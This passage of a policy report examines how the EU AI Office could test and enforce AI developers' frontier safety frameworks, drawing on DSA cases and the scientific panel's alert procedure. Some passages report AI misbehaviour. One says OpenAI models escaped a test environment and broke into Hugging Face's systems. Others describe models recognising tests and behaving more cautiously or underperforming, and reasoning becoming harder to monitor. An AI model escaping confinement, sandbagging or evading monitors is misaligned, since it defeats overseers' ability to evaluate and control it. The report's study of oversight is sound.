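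High scores are also weak evidence of how a company behaves. Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second in both studies, and they are the two companies that received formal requests from the AI Office in October 2026 about security incidents.

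## What does EU supervision of online platforms show about rejecting a weak risk assessment?

The Commission has already punished companies for weak risk assessments, though it has not yet ruled on an AI developer's framework. In 2026 it fined the online marketplaces Temu and AliExpress under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that makes very large online platforms assess and reduce systemic risks. In both cases it objected to the assessment itself as well as to the illegal products on sale. The Commission's digital department runs these cases and also houses the AI Office, so officials who judge frameworks can draw on their colleagues' experience. However, the two cases took 19 and 28 months. The Commission could also buy and test the products in question, but it has no equally simple way to test for biological weapons risks.

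### What the DSA requires

The DSA's strictest rules cover services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines. The companies that run them have three main duties:

- **Assess the risks (Article 34).** The company must "diligently" identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, operation and use of its service. It must do this at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must be specific to the service.
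- **Mitigate them (Article 35).** The measures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, and they must fit the risks the company has found.
- **Pay for an independent audit (Article 37).** Auditors check each year whether the company meets these and other duties. If their opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to explain what it will change, or why it won't follow their advice.

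The company must assess risks including illegal content, threats to fundamental rights and elections, and harm to children or public health. It must later publish the assessment and the audit report, though it may remove confidential information.

If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings and send the company preliminary findings. The company can reply, and the Commission can then fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, twice the percentage in the AI Act's rules for models. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing a case.

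### Weak evidence: Temu and AliExpress

Temu is the closest precedent for a vague framework. The Commission opened proceedings on 31 October 2024 and published preliminary findings on 28 July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission accuses Temu of breaching DSA*. On 28 May 2026 it fined the company €200 million. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults in Temu's 2024 risk assessment:

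- Temu relied on general information about e-commerce instead of specific evidence about its own service.
- It seriously underestimated how often EU consumers were likely to come across illegal items.
- It didn't properly assess how its own design, including its recommender systems and its promotions with influencers, could spread illegal products.

The Commission had strong evidence that Temu's assessment was wrong. An independent organisation bought products for the Commission in a mystery shopping exercise, and a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained chemicals above legal limits or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. The Commission also used customs data, information from third parties and Temu's replies to two formal requests for information.

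The Next Web's *Brussels fines Temu €200M under the DSA for unsafe baby toys* argues that the Commission penalised a procedural failure, not the existence of unsafe products. This is legally correct because the decision covers only the duty to assess risks. But the unsafe products were the best evidence that Temu had assessed its risks badly. Without them, Temu could have argued that general information about e-commerce described its own service well enough. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Temu disagrees with the decision.

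Besides fining Temu, the Commission required it to submit an action plan by 28 August, and announced on 26 October that it had accepted the plan. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), the plan includes a risk analysis specific to Temu's own service and "reliable metrics" for judging its safeguards. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026, so the Commission should receive a corrected assessment around late February 2027, nearly 28 months after it opened the case.

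On 17 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Temu's product checks, content moderation and sanctions for traders were weak or ineffective (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports that Temu rated toys, electronics and cosmetics as high risk but didn't prioritise them for physical checks. An AI developer's framework has the same problem if a model can reach a higher risk tier without triggering any extra safeguards.

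The Commission opened its case against AliExpress, owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, on 14 March 2024. On 18 June 2025 it accepted binding commitments on some issues and issued preliminary findings on AliExpress's handling of illegal products. On 20 July 2026 it fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest DSA fine up to that point. The fine covers breaches of both the duty to assess risks and the separate duty to mitigate them, as PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) explains.

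AliExpress overestimated how well its system detected and removed illegal products, and it hadn't adequately assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious ones, according to *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*. Ernicke reports in *Digital Services Act* that the company relied on a single metric that covered only part of its moderation. An AI developer could make the same mistake by citing the share of dangerous prompts its filter blocks without testing how easily users can get around the filter. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) concludes that platforms need "robust evidence and meaningful metrics".

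AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it planned to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*). Its action plan was due on 20 October 2026. If the Commission follows the timetable it used for Temu, it should decide on the plan by about 20 December.

### No assessment before launch: TikTok Lite and Grok

The Commission acted much faster when it suspected that a company had launched a feature without assessing its risks at all. In April 2024 TikTok introduced TikTok Lite in France and Spain. This version of its app let users earn points toward rewards through activities such as watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission was concerned that the scheme could be addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok hadn't assessed this risk before the launch.

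The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April 2024 and announced that it was considering suspending the rewards scheme. Two days later TikTok suspended the scheme on its own, and then offered to withdraw it from the EU permanently. On 5 August the Commission made that commitment binding and closed the case without fining TikTok or finding that it had broken the law.

This case was unusually easy because it's simple to check whether an assessment exists, and TikTok could drop the scheme without much damage to its main business. The AI Office would have a similar advantage against a signatory that submitted no framework. But a company that had to choose between defending a vague risk tier and withdrawing its best model would have far more reason to fight than TikTok did.

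The Commission's case about Grok, xAI's chatbot, is harder. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social media platform X asked Grok to turn photos of real people, including children, into sexualised images. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks of Grok's functions, including before it deployed them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the investigation was still open on 3 December.

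Vergnolle writes that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system, though X might argue that it is a separate service. On Vergnolle's view, a company can't avoid assessing a risk by deciding that the product behind it is out of scope.

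The same problem could arise under the Code if an AI developer wrote a careful framework for the models it sells but ignored a more capable model that only its staff use, although Measure 1.1 requires the framework to take account of such models.

### Ignoring outside evidence: TikTok's design and Meta

The Commission has also questioned whether companies properly assess features central to their business. It opened a wider case against TikTok on 19 February 2024 and issued preliminary findings in February 2026 on the app's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission provisionally found that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how these features could harm users' wellbeing and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time children spend on the app at night.

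The findings were still preliminary in September 2026, when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reviewed recent cases in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026). The review also describes preliminary findings against Meta over children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary" because Meta hadn't adequately considered outside evidence about how many young children use its services and how vulnerable they are.

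Both companies can still contest these findings. If the Commission confirms them, it will have taken the position that a company can't rely on its own judgement alone when good evidence contradicts that judgement. AI developers also rely heavily on their own judgement. OpenAI, for example, makes a "holistic judgment" on whether a model has reached a risk tier. The AI Office could accept that approach in principle but still object if OpenAI ignored a relevant study by outside researchers.

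### How long the cases took

The table gives the position in early December 2026, except for TikTok's design, where it gives the position in early September.

| Case | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Outcome | Time since opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | 22 April 2024 | None | Binding commitments on 5 August 2024 | 105 days to the end |
| Temu's risk assessment | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | €200 million fine on 28 May 2026 | 19 months to the fine |
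| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | €550 million fine on 20 July 2026 | 28 months to the fine |
| Temu's safeguards | 31 October 2024 | 17 November 2026 | Open | 25 months so far |
| TikTok's design | 19 February 2024 | February 2026 | Open in September 2026 | 24 months to the preliminary findings |
| Grok on X | 26 January 2026 | None reported | Open | 10 months so far |

If the Commission opens its first AI Act cases in December 2026 or January 2027, as press reports suggest, it would impose a fine in July or August 2028 if they took as long as the Temu case, or in April or May 2029 if they took as long as the AliExpress case. By then, the companies would probably have released several new models and rewritten their frameworks more than once.

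A fine could still be worthwhile after a company has changed its framework, because it may deter other companies. According to *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026), the AliExpress fine was for conduct until at least June 2025, so the Commission punished conduct that was more than a year old. But a fine for past conduct can't prevent the release of a dangerous model. If the AI Office wants a better framework before the next launch, it will usually need to persuade the company to change it voluntarily or to offer binding commitments, as TikTok did.

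### Applying the same test to a framework

Although the services are very different, the Commission has looked for similar things in each case. Much of its test comes directly from Articles 34 and 35. The table applies that test to Larkfield and its biological tier of "significant help", a term Larkfield does not define.

| What the Commission expects | Example from a platform case | Question for Larkfield |
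|---|---|---|
| The assessment is specific to the service | Temu used general information about e-commerce | Could any other AI company have written the same tier? |
| It rests on good evidence | AliExpress relied on one metric that covered part of its moderation | Which tests show whether L1 has reached the tier, and what do they miss? |
| It covers the company's own design choices | Temu didn't properly assess its recommender systems | Has Larkfield considered how new tools or wider access would change the risk? |
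| The company does it before launch | The Commission suspected that TikTok hadn't assessed TikTok Lite | Did Larkfield define the tier before it saw L1's results? |
| Suitable safeguards follow | Temu didn't prioritise high-risk products for physical checks | What must Larkfield do once L1 reaches the tier? |

Larkfield's tier does badly on the first two rows because it could appear in any company's framework and no test determines whether L1 has reached it. The Temu decision gives the AI Office a good reason to treat these as faults in Larkfield's risk assessment, not just in its writing.

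However, neither of the two fines was for vague wording alone. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that Temu's assessment "lacks specificity", and also that it underestimated concrete risks, lacked solid evidence and wasn't comprehensive. The AI Office would have a much stronger case against Larkfield if it could also show that Larkfield had misjudged what L1 can do.

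### Have platforms' assessments improved?

Critics of the DSA still find that companies overlook or play down important risks. Vergnolle points out that one of X's reports called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a "low risk item". X's reports mostly treated protecting minors as checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform, so they paid too little attention to the risk that adults would use X to create or share images of abuse. According to Vergnolle, Grok users generated and shared at least 23,000 such images on X.

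The newest reports show some progress. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that companies now consider generative AI across all kinds of harm, whereas in 2025 most had treated it as an emerging threat. In its 2026 report, X acknowledges that AI features can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce. But it mostly discusses images that people make elsewhere, even though the Commission is investigating images that people made with Grok on X itself.

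Scott and Jahangir also warn that the reports don't show whether companies are keeping users safe. TikTok, for instance, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether this was all the AI-generated video on the platform, so the number alone can't show how well the labelling works.

The Commission has responded to poor assessments with enforcement. When it fined Temu, Virkkunen said that risk assessments "are not box-ticking exercises". The Commission also published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies, in their 2026 reports, compared their processes with the guidelines. Snapchat added to its assessment the risks of children under 13 using the app and of criminals recruiting children. Meta wrote that it had "fully integrated" the guidelines.

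Companies responded to the guidelines on minors within about a year, less time than the Commission took to decide either marketplace case. That is some reason to think guidance on what makes a risk tier measurable could help. Still, a company can adapt its report to new guidance without changing much else. The Commission's criticism of Meta's assessment of under-13s is a good reason to be cautious about Meta's claim.

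### How far does the comparison hold?

The Commission has a clearer legal basis for rejecting a risk assessment under the DSA than under the AI Act. Article 34 of the DSA specifies what a good assessment looks like, while Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't, so the Commission could fine Temu without relying on a voluntary code. The AI Act's Code is more demanding than Article 34 in requiring measurable tiers, but its measures aren't law.

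Independent audits also help the Commission supervise platforms. FTI Consulting, Pornhub's auditor, rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row after it refused to introduce site-wide age verification. An official who reads that report knows where to look. Under the Code, by contrast, a company assesses its own framework, and no outside auditor has to check its conclusions. But an audit doesn't always change what a platform does. Pornhub, for example, kept its policy after a bad rating.

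Publication also helps. Because X's reports are public, Vergnolle could see that X had left out Grok. If Larkfield left a model out of its framework, outside researchers might never find out, and the AI Office would have to notice the omission itself. The Office should at least have time to read each framework closely, because so few companies have to write one.

The biggest difference between the Temu case and assessing AI risks is the evidence. EU law limits the chemicals in toys, and a laboratory can measure them. No comparable limit exists for how much a model may help someone make a biological weapon, and the Commission can't wait for attacks to find out whether a company has underestimated the risk. The Commission can test a model's capabilities, but experts may disagree about what the results mean for real attacks. Cyber offence is closer to the Temu case because evaluators can give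 a model realistic targets and count how many it breaks into.

The Commission also has better remedies under the DSA. It required Temu to plan a new risk assessment, and it can impose penalty payments that grow over time if Temu doesn't comply with the decision. It has no equivalent power to make an AI developer rewrite a vague tier.

Politics may also make it harder to act against AI companies. Both fines for weak risk assessments were imposed on Chinese marketplaces, and the Commission has yet to complete a case against an American company over the quality of its risk assessment. Most of the leading signatories are American, and Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement of the DSA. This doesn't prove that the Commission treats American companies more gently. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, though for other breaches, and it's easier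 to test toys than to assess the effects of a recommender system.

ChatGPT will soon make it possible to compare the two laws more directly. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is the first AI chatbot covered by these rules, and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply, according to Stanciuc (2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI therefore has to assess ChatGPT's risks under the DSA, pay for an independent audit and publish the results, but its framework for the underlying models does not need an independent audit.

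OpenAI might use its DSA risk assessment to defend its framework. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, the Commission should presume that a model embedded in a designated platform or search engine meets the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks arise that the DSA doesn't cover. That presumption could help OpenAI on harmful manipulation, for which its public framework has no tiers, because the DSA covers threats to elections and public debate. The argument would be much weaker for loss of control, which the DSA's list of risks doesn't mention.

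## Can the AI Office check a framework's claims or only read them?

The AI Office has strong legal powers to test a company's claims about a model, but few staff to use them, and some of a framework's claims can't be tested. These limits matter more once a company has fixed its vague wording, because a precise claim can still be false.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented signatory, adopts the specific cyber tier, which a model reaches when it completes three of ten simulated attacks. Larkfield then reports that its model L1 completed only one. The AI Office can no longer object that the tier isn't measurable. But Larkfield may have given L1 poor tools, left some safeguards on, or tested an earlier version than the one it sells, and an official who only reads the documents could easily miss any of these problems.

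| Larkfield's claim | How the AI Office could check it |
|---|---|
| L1 completes only one of the ten attacks | Repeat the test with the safeguards off |
| The filters stop criminals from using L1 for attacks | Try to get around them as an ordinary user would |
| Thieves can't easily copy L1 | Examine the computers that host it |
| The chief risk officer decides whether a model has reached a tier | Request dated internal records |
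| No model will reach the next tier before 2029 | Examine the assumptions, then wait |

To check the claim about the chief risk officer, the Office depends on what Larkfield hands over, because the Digital Omnibus introduced on-site inspections for AI systems but not for models. The Office can fine Larkfield for misleading answers, but only if it detects them.

### How deep the Commission's access can go

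The implementing regulation of July 2026 spells out how evaluations under Article 92 of the AI Act work. When the European Commission requests access to a model, Article 2 of the regulation requires it to specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. The access may include:

- a programming interface, through which the evaluators' software sends the model questions and receives its answers;
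- the source code;
- the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running.

The Commission may also request every level of access that the company's employees have. Evaluators could repeat Larkfield's ten attacks through an interface alone if Larkfield switched off the safeguards. With the weights, they could also retrain L1 to stop refusing requests, and so learn what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

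The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission may set minimum speeds. Speed matters because an evaluation that needs 10,000 runs would take more than three months if the company allowed only 100 a day.

Article 2 also lets the Commission require a company to disable logging that could record the evaluators' activity. The company could otherwise see the test questions and might train its model to handle them well without making the model safer in general.

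CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, objected to much of this when the Commission consulted on a draft in April. It argued that access through an interface should be the preferred method and that any access to a model should be a last resort. It called employee-level access a "dangerous precedent" that went far beyond similar EU rules. In the final text, the Commission changed some of the provisions CCIA Europe had raised but kept its main powers.

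| Subject | CCIA Europe's objection to the draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | The list of types of access is unlimited and disproportionate | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", but can still reach employee level and beyond |
| Logging | The Commission should not be able to have it disabled | It can, but only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require |
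| Choice of expert | Companies have no formal way to object | Companies may submit reasoned observations, but have no veto |
| Experts' security | The Commission should have to verify it | The Commission must assess it before an appointment, and experts must maintain it |
| Members of the scientific panel | The Commission should not appoint them directly | It still can |

CCIA Europe's best argument is that companies use logs to detect intruders. Article 55 requires companies to protect their models, and if someone stole an evaluator's password while logging was off, the company might not notice its weights being copied. The association suggested controlled test environments that keep the logs. The final wording allows a compromise in which Larkfield records who connects and how much data leaves its systems, but not the questions or answers.

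Its last-resort argument is weaker, because Article 92 makes a lack of information a condition only for evaluating compliance, not for investigating systemic risk.

Officials can test some models without the company's help. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre are testing Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, alongside American and European ones, as Stanciuc reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (2026). Closed models are harder to test. The EU waited three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). A formal decision under Article 2 would at least set a deadline.

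### Choosing outside experts

When the Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model, Article 3 of the implementing regulation lists what it must consider in judging their independence:

- whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer;
- whether the Commission has appointed the expert to conduct evaluations before;
- whether the expert has had contracts with the company in question, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

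A recent contract with an AI developer doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. An automatic ban would be difficult to apply, because people who know how to test these models often learned by working for the companies that make them. SecureBio, for example, helped xAI develop its test of restricted biology questions and also belongs to the consortium developing biological evaluations for the AI Office. If the Commission wanted SecureBio to evaluate Grok, it would have to consider any contract between SecureBio and xAI from the previous year. It would also have to consider contracts with xAI's competitors, which could give an expert a reason to be too harsh.

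Experts must declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment and keep what they learn confidential. If a company objects to an expert, the Commission may end the appointment only if the company's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the AI Act's criteria. CCIA Europe worried that one expert could evaluate several competing companies and leak trade secrets between them. The regulation allows an expert to evaluate competitors, though the Commission must take earlier appointments into account.

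Article 4 gives the Commission several ways to find experts. It can publish an open call and use the replies to build a standing list, from which it can later choose experts without a new selection procedure. This would save time when a dangerous model is already on the market. The Commission can also follow the EU's procurement rules or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. CCIA Europe objected to direct appointments because the panel also warns the AI Office about systemic risks, so a member could end up testing whether the panel's own warning was right.

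### Evaluators whom the companies hire

Companies will probably choose and pay the evaluators who do most of the outside testing. These evaluators' reports go into the Model Report, so the AI Office needs to know how far to trust them.

On 21 October 2026 the European Commission published a report on the AI Office's plans for judging these evaluators. The Office wants to score them on qualifications and independence, and to publish at least parts of the scoring system. A qualified evaluator needs expertise in the relevant field, such as biology, and the skills to evaluate a model for systemic risk. An independent evaluator must be free from the company's managerial, financial and operational influence.

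The Office presented the proposal at an online workshop on 15 July to experts from 19 organisations. The experts were broadly positive but asked for clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The report gives the Office's current views, which may change, so a company can't yet treat a good score as official approval.

The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop makes clear that these requirements don't apply to the experts the Commission appoints under Article 92. An evaluator might therefore be independent enough for Larkfield to hire but not for the Commission to appoint.

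A scoring system would help the Office discount a flattering report from an evaluator that gets most of its income from Larkfield, but it wouldn't show whether Larkfield gave a good evaluator enough time or the right version of L1.

### Staff and money

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* adds that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the evaluation unit, probably the same one.

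A second unit handles regulation and compliance. The two units had 71 people in total when enforcement began, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts across both in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) describes an open letter in which eight think tanks asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, up from 36. Even if all 40 new posts went to the safety unit, it would have only about half of the 160.

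If the Code's drafters were right to expect 5 to 15 providers of models with systemic risk, the unit's 36 to 40 people amount to at least two per provider. That is enough to read every framework closely, but not to repeat each company's tests for all four specified risks whenever a new model comes out, which is why the Office also pays outside groups to develop evaluations.

Hiring is difficult for the AI Office because AI companies pay much more. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. At the time, the Office still lacked a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser.

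Criticism of the Office grew in autumn 2026, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises two prominent examples. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. The New York Times reported that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement of the AI Act and the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needs.

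Some of this criticism is about the law more than the Office. Both examples concern the events of July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, as The New York Times noted, and more staff at the Office wouldn't have changed that.

### Models that notice they are being tested

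Even a well-staffed evaluation can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. It may then behave more cautiously than it would with real users, or perform worse than it could. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Bad results are still informative, because a model that completes five attacks in a test has shown that it is able to.

This affects claims about a model's tendencies most. Larkfield might write that L1 doesn't try to avoid human control, citing 1,000 tests in which it never did so. That result is weak evidence if L1 could tell that each one was a test. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, look at records of real use, or read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The Commission's power to inspect a model's internal state could also help, since it may show signs that the model has recognised a test.

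Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful, though. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. The company released the model anyway, treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would accept no further loss of monitorability. In October 2026 Virkkunen said more generally that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate, and that proper testing takes highly qualified specialists, experience and time (InternetUA, *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту*, 2026).

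### Putting evaluators inside the companies

In an informal paper in October 2026, Hungary proposed the most ambitious solution, a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would be involved while a company was still developing and testing a model. They would assess the risks and could slow or stop development of a model they considered dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, argues that voluntary commitments by companies aren't enough (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*).

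Such a team could see what a later evaluation would miss, such as staff repeating a failed test until the model passed. But a power to stop development would probably require a new law, because the AI Act excludes most research and development before a model reaches the market. The arrangement would also need many more people, since placing three experts in each of seven leading signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) would take 21, more than half of a 36-person unit. Companies that dislike giving the Commission employee-level access for one evaluation would presumably object even more to a permanent team.

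The AI Office is exploring a milder version. On 27 November 2026 it invited experts to an online workshop on "embedded evaluations", to be held in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes these as evaluations in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The call doesn't propose giving evaluators the power to stop a model.

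Most of the important details are undecided. The Office asks whether evaluators should see training data, incident records and models that a company uses only internally, and whether they should stay continuously or visit periodically. It also asks what they could publish and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may become reluctant to criticise them, so the workshop may discuss rotating evaluators and imposing a waiting period between jobs.

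Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has already committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. Martino Lena notes that he did so only days after Anthropic had withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK's AI Security Institute before release. She argues that a regulator shouldn't have to depend on voluntary access, because a company can give or withhold it for its own reasons.

### A public list of choices, and power to check the numbers

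Martino Lena doesn't think access is enough on its own. Extra evaluators would still judge a model against standards the company had set, and better science can't settle what counts as "harmful". She proposes a public list of value judgements, which the AI Office could use to see which companies regularly make unusual choices, and then challenge them.

The list would help the Office decide what to investigate, but it wouldn't verify anything. Larkfield could openly explain why it set its limit at three attacks and still misreport how many L1 completed.

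In another open letter, this one to the European Council, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported the letter.

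For evaluation results, the Commission already has the legal power it needs and mostly lacks people. Computing power is harder to check, even with full access to a model. A common rule of thumb for a model that uses all its weights on every piece of text is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments in training

Suppose L1 has 100 billion weights. Training it on 10 trillion fragments of text would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Training it on 20 trillion would take about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Evaluators with a copy of L1 could count its weights, but they couldn't tell from the copy how much text Larkfield had used.

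They would need training records, and Article 2 mentions only the infrastructure that hosts a model, not the computers that trained it. The list isn't exhaustive, so the Commission could try to ask for more. It could also request the records as documents, but it would again be relying on Larkfield's paperwork unless it could compare them with independent evidence, such as a cloud company's bills or a data centre's electricity use.

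## What can the scientific panel's alerts add?

The AI Office has few specialists of its own, but it can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. If the panel suspects that a model is dangerous, it can send the Office a formal warning called a qualified alert, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. An alert has to be about a model, so the panel can't issue one because a company's framework is vague unless it also has evidence of what the company's model can do. The Commission had not announced any alert by early December 2026.

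### Who sits on the panel

The panel's legal basis is Article 68 of the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, the panel's tasks include warning the AI Office about systemic risks, helping to develop evaluation methods and advising on which models pose systemic risk. Its members may not take instructions from anyone.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. It requires at least four-fifths of them to be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one country. The current panel has 49 such members, one more than the minimum.

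The Commission took applications for the panel from June to September 2025 and appointed it on 1 June 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). By then, companies' duties had applied for ten months, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start two months later.

The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to the European Commission. The panel includes Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code, and Markus Anderljung, who helped write a rubric for grading frameworks. It therefore has people well placed to judge whether a risk tier is measurable.

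Panel members can't work for an AI provider during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publicly declare any other interests that might compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives.

Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* argues that the best experts often have some links to industry, such as research grants or contracts to test models, and that this is acceptable if enough other members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. That is reasonable for a vote of 60 people, but less reassuring for the panel's individual tasks, which the Commission can give to teams of three.

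The panel's independence rules cover ties to AI companies but not to the Commission. The list of members, last updated on 5 November, includes Alessandro Abate, who appears to be the same person as the AI Office's chief scientific adviser.

### How an alert works

The European Commission's *Article 90* gives two grounds for an alert. The panel must have "reason to suspect" either that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk. Article 90 and the 2025 regulation together create this procedure:

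1. One or more members decide to prepare an alert. They can do this at any time and don't need the AI Office's permission.
2. They collect evidence. If at least three members ask for a hearing with outside parties, the chair may have the panel's secretariat organise one.
3. They write the alert, which must name a contact point at the provider, describe the relevant facts and give reasons. They may add anything else they consider relevant, including information they have gathered themselves.
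4. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 of 60.
5. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure interface.
6. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.
7. Before it acts, the AI Office informs the AI Board of member states. It doesn't need the Board's consent.
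8. If the AI Office acts, the secretariat consults the chair and appoints three panel members to advise the Commission on the measures.

The Future of Life Institute recommended a simple majority in its comments on the draft regulation. The majority is of all members, not just those who vote, so an abstention normally has the same effect as a vote against. The panel's rules of procedure could reduce this effect, since they may provide for a "silence procedure", in which members who don't object count as agreeing.

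Two weeks is short by the AI Act's standards. When a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate a suspected breach involving an AI *system*, the Office has up to four months to reply, under the amendments in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the two weeks start only once the alert is complete, and the regulation lets the AI Office ask the panel for more information at any point before it decides, with no limit on how often.

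After an alert, the Commission may request information from the provider, evaluate the model or request measures. It could already do most of this without one, so an alert mainly adds pressure to decide. An alert can't replace the evaluation the Commission needs before requesting mitigation measures.

### Asking for a provider's documents

The European Commission's *Recital 163* explains that the panel can ask the Commission to require a provider to supply the documents or information the panel needs for its work. The panel can't demand anything from a company directly.

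A rapporteur, the panel member who leads a particular task, must make the request, and at least a third of the members (20 of 60) must authorise it. The rapporteur has to show that the panel can't carry out the task without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to assess the complete request, taking account of the company's trade secrets. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons.

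If the AI Office agrees, the Commission can send the company a formal request for information. Only the rapporteur and the task's contributors, normally two, may see the reply, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first explain how they will keep it confidential, and the AI Office can still withhold the documents if it foresees a security risk.

These limits protect companies but make it hard to base an alert on confidential evidence. If three members have seen a company's internal test results, the alert still needs votes from at least 28 others who haven't.

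Members who start work on an alert by themselves also need an appointed rapporteur before they can ask for information. The regulation leaves that appointment to the Commission or the secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Joint Research Centre. The AI Office therefore has a say in whether the panel can get evidence for an alert that the Office might not welcome.

The panel also has no automatic right to see the unredacted frameworks that signatories send to the AI Office. Without help from the Office, members would have to judge a framework from its public summary, if the company has published one.

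### Could a vague framework justify an alert?

A vague framework doesn't justify an alert by itself, because the test under Article 90 is whether the *model* poses a risk. But the framework can help explain why a dangerous model has too few safeguards.

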